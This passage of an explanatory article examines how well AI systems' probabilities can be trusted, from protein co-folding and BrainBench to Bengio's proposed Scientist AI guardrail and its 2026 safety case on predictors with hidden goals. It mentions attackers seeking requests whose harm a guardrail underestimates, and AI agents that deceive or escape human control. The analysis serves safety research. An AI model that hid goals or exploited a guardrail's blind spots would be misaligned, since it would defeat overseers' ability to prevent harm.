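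These results are about ranking, so an agreement score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. The 25 positions can also agree on a wrong answer, since they all come from one model.

Predictions may suffer less when only the ligand is new. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three co-folding models on ligands of a single enzyme, including some unlike those in the training data. AlphaFold 3 placed the centre of the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of its true location in 92% of 489 structures, against 80% for an established docking program, which fits ligands into a known protein structure. This standard is easier to meet than the one in Runs N' Poses, because a ligand in the right place but turned the wrong way can still meet it.

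For short protein fragments called peptides, *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* found the opposite ranking. Co-folding models did much worse on complexes that didn't duplicate their training data, while 73.7% of the docking program HADDOCK's first predictions were highly accurate. But HADDOCK was given the protein in the shape it takes when the peptide binds, which a chemist working on a new target may not know.

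### Language models and unpublished results

Language models can also predict the outcome of an experiment from a description of it. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, which tests this ability. Each question pairs the original abstract of a recent neuroscience paper with a version that has the same background and method but a changed result. Language models chose the original more often than human experts did, and a model with extra training on neuroscience papers did better still. Like the experts, the models were more often right when they were more confident.

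The models didn't state a percentage. As *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes, the test takes the version with the lower perplexity as the model's answer and the difference in perplexity as its confidence. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

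where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. A larger difference went with higher accuracy, so confidence ranked the answers usefully. But a difference in perplexity isn't a probability, and the obvious way to turn it into one gives extreme values. The model's probability for a whole text is $\text{PPL}^{-n}$. If two abstracts of 250 tokens have perplexities of 10.0 and 10.2, the first is $1.02^{250} \approx 141$ times as probable. Comparing the two directly would therefore give 99.3% confidence for a barely noticeable difference.

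It is also unclear how much scientific reasoning the test requires. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* trained models on scientific text with the order reversed, and they also did well on BrainBench. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners. Patterns in earlier papers can be enough to recognise a plausible result, but they may help less when an experiment contradicts expectations based on those papers. Choosing between two finished abstracts is also easier than predicting a result without options, because one of the abstracts contains the true result.

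## A proposed AI scientist whose safety depends on its probabilities

An overconfident model in chemistry or biology usually leads to a wasted experiment. Scientist AI, a design that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025, would also use probabilities to decide which actions other AI systems may take, so an overconfident estimate could allow a harmful action. The system was still being built in November 2026, so for now one can judge it only by its theory and by measurements on other systems.

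### Theories first, then answers

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that humans could lose control of AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. Their proposed alternative would only explain observations and answer questions. Its world model generates causal theories in ordinary or formal language. Its inference machine, a neural network, uses these theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. The system keeps no memory between questions, and its training objective doesn't depend on how its answers affect the world.

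The world model is meant to keep many theories at once. It weights each theory $T$ by its length $L(T)$ in bits and by how well it fits the data $D$:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)}\, P(D \mid T)$$

A theory that takes 10 more bits to write down is 1,024 times less probable than another that fits equally well. The answer to a question is then the average over all theories:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(y \mid x, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

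This is the Bayesian average from earlier, but taken over theories instead of settings of a network's weights. Nobody can list all the theories, so neural networks would learn to generate probable ones and approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues expect a good theory to need far less data than a network that learns answers directly. For instance, the rules of the game Go fit on a page, but playing it well takes a large network. The world model could also generate unlimited synthetic training examples, including situations that are rare in real data.

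Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop such systems. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading AI models were developing dangerous behaviours such as deception. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation and named scientific research and drug discovery among the possible uses. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports a further CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. LawZero's most detailed publication since then is a mathematical safety case from mid-2026, which contains no experiments. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described researchers as still building the system.

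### Probabilities that block actions

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. If a safety rule has several plausible readings, the guardrail should consider all of them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the safety case, give an exact rule for the system's own answers. With $Q$ for its estimated probabilities and $H$ for the harmful event, the guardrail withholds an answer when

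$$\text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha$$

where $\text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\alpha$ is a threshold that people choose. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds its answer. If it estimates a 0.2% chance after release, the difference is 0.69 and the guardrail withholds the answer. But if the true chance is 2% and the system estimates 0.12%, the difference is only 0.18 and the answer goes out. With the true chance, the difference would have been 3.0.

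This underestimate would add only about 0.0004 to the squared error, so a guardrail could have an excellent Brier score and still miss the cases that matter. The guardrail is also likely to face unfamiliar questions, because a capable agent may propose something nobody has tried, and an attacker may search for requests whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

### Two theories and a missing third

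Suppose two theories are equally long and fit all existing data equally well, so each has a probability of one half. For a new experiment, the first theory predicts a positive result with probability 0.95, and the second with probability 0.05. The average is $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.50$.

Ordinary training does not reward a network for finding the second theory once it has found the first. If each theory is right in half of many such cases, a system that has learned only one will be 95% confident but wrong half the time. Its average squared error will be 0.45, compared with 0.25 for a system that averages the two theories' predictions.

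The average depends on the equal weights. If the second theory took 10 more bits to write down, the average would be 0.949, almost the same as if the system had never found that theory. A theory's length depends on the language used to express it, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is an important question.

Suppose neither theory is right. A third theory of the same length fits the old data equally well and is correct, but the system hasn't found it. The table adds a second experiment, for which the two known theories make the same prediction.

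| Probability of a positive result | First theory | Second theory | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Second experiment | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the first experiment, the average is too high, but a user who sees 0.50 can at least tell that the result is uncertain. In the second, the user gets no such warning. Averaging helps when the known theories disagree, but it can't reveal a mistake they share.

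Even a negative result in the second experiment wouldn't correct the system. Both known theories gave that result a probability of 0.05, so their relative weights would stay the same and the prediction for a repeat would still be 0.95. If the system then found the third theory, that one negative result would give that theory a weight of 0.90 and lower the prediction to 0.14.

The system would also have little reason to run the second experiment. Bengio and colleagues want it to favour experiments that are expected to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right. It would calculate that the first experiment would remove, on average, 0.71 of the 1 bit of uncertainty between the two theories, and that the second would remove none. Yet the second is the one that could show that both theories are wrong.

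### What more computation can fix

Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make the system more accurate and safer. To see how far this goes, write $P_n$ for the probability that a perfect Bayesian calculation would give from the available data, and $P^*$ for the true probability. Then the error of the system's estimate $Q$ satisfies

$$|Q - P^*| \le |Q - P_n| + |P_n - P^*|$$

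More computation can reduce the first term on the right, but the second depends on the data and the prior. In the second experiment, a perfect calculation would include the third theory and give $(0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05)/3 = 0.65$. So enough computation would lower the estimate from 0.95 to 0.65, but only new data could bring it close to 0.05.

The argument for the first term relies on training objectives whose only optimum is the perfect calculation. Because the training examples are synthetic, training can continue as long as computing power is available. But researchers have so far used these methods only on short theories in single domains, with networks much smaller than those in leading AI systems.

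The system also has to find the right theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to looking for every mountain on a map with only an altimeter, and they accept that only checking every spot would guarantee success. They propose giving the system all existing scientific theories. That would stop it from overlooking a known theory, but it could still miss one that no scientist has thought of yet, and a new experiment may require such a theory.

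The 2026 safety case includes a proof that, with enough training, overconfidence becomes vanishingly rare on the questions the system gets in use. An answer counts as overconfident if the system's probability is within $\rho/2$ of 0 or 1 while $P_n$, the result of a perfect calculation, is more than $\rho$ away from the same extreme. With $\rho = 0.1$, an estimate of 0.96 is overconfident if $P_n$ is 0.85.

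However, the proof assumes that the system's estimates converge to $P_n$ on those same questions. Each failure is by definition a gap of more than $\rho/2$ between the estimate and $P_n$, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The experiments on distribution shift cast doubt on whether a network trained on some questions will converge on unfamiliar ones.

A low failure rate can also hide failures on unusual questions. If one question in 10,000 concerns a new kind of hazard, the system could be overconfident on every such question and still have a failure rate of 0.01%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some overconfidence can remain, and compare it to how established theories failed when experiments reached untested conditions. Bengio is less cautious in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, where he argues that people can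 trust such a system when its stated confidence is high.

### Dishonest predictors and honest mistakes

The main theorem of the safety case is about hidden goals. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would raise the risk of a chosen harm too much even with the guardrail in place:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with about the same training loss. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C$ is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, and that $R$ is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. For example, suppose harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot requires 100 wrong safety judgments per user, and 1% of predictors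 make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale. Under distribution shift, errors often have a common cause. If all 10,000 judgments depend on one hazard that 1% of predictors fail to detect, the share is 1%, even if none of those predictors has a hidden goal.

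The theorem also measures danger by $P_n$, not by the true probability of harm, so a predictor that misses a hazard doesn't count as dangerous if the available data don't reveal that hazard. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data would reveal such hazards, and they exclude harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions and doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes.

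### Objections and safety margins

One objection to the safety case is that exact Bayesian calculation is impossible and data are always limited. Bengio and colleagues reply that the guardrail can use its estimates cautiously. If people accept a 1% probability of harm and the estimate may be off by 0.4 percentage points, the guardrail should allow only actions with an estimated probability of harm below 0.6%. When uncertainty is large, the system should give no answer.

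But someone has to know how large the error could be on an unfamiliar question. The 2025 proposal suggests using existing methods to estimate a network's errors and cites an introduction to conformal prediction. The usual form of conformal prediction can fail on unfamiliar data, as it did for steels from new sources. The safety case leaves measuring the errors caused by limited computation to future work.

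Another objection is that most of the training text records what people claimed, whereas users will ask what is true, so their questions will differ in form from most of the data. Bengio and colleagues would train the system to treat "someone wrote that X" as an observation and the truth of X as one of its possible causes. The system would then have to estimate whether X is true to explain why people wrote it. Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to explain claims from many sources more compactly than separate explanations for each claim would, but they describe this as an assumption to test.

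### Which measured failures apply

The failures of language models are the most relevant to LawZero's short-term plan, which is to make a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model. The guardrail could inherit the overconfidence that post-training causes. Training for accurate confidence may not fix this on new subjects, since its benefits only partly carried over in tests by Finlay and colleagues. The long-term plan is to train a system from scratch, which avoids the effects of earlier post-training. But its inference machine would still be a neural network and could give wrong probabilities on questions unlike its training examples.

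Afrin and Shihab's proof that unlabelled data can't reveal miscalibration applies to both versions, so any guarantee needs assumptions about how the new data relate to the old. Bengio and colleagues assume that the system can express a correct theory, and that future events follow mechanisms that operated in the past. Under these assumptions, a correct theory would still hold in new conditions, where a pattern learned from examples might fail. This is a good reason to prefer explicit theories, provided the system finds the correct one.

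The results on images are less conclusive. Bayesian neural networks whose posteriors were sampled almost exactly did poorly on damaged photographs, partly because their prior allowed large weights on irrelevant pixels. A prior that favours short theories might avoid this, since a theory that uses such a pixel is longer than one that ignores it. Deep ensembles also differ from Scientist AI, because ordinary training does not ensure that their members represent different explanations.

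More encouragingly, language models nearly tied with professional forecasters. This shows that neural networks can give good probabilities for events that happen after their training, although recent news and past precedents often helped the models.

A more direct test would be to remove a known theory, and the experiments that led to it, from the training data. Researchers could then check whether the system becomes less confident about experiments that only the missing theory predicts correctly.
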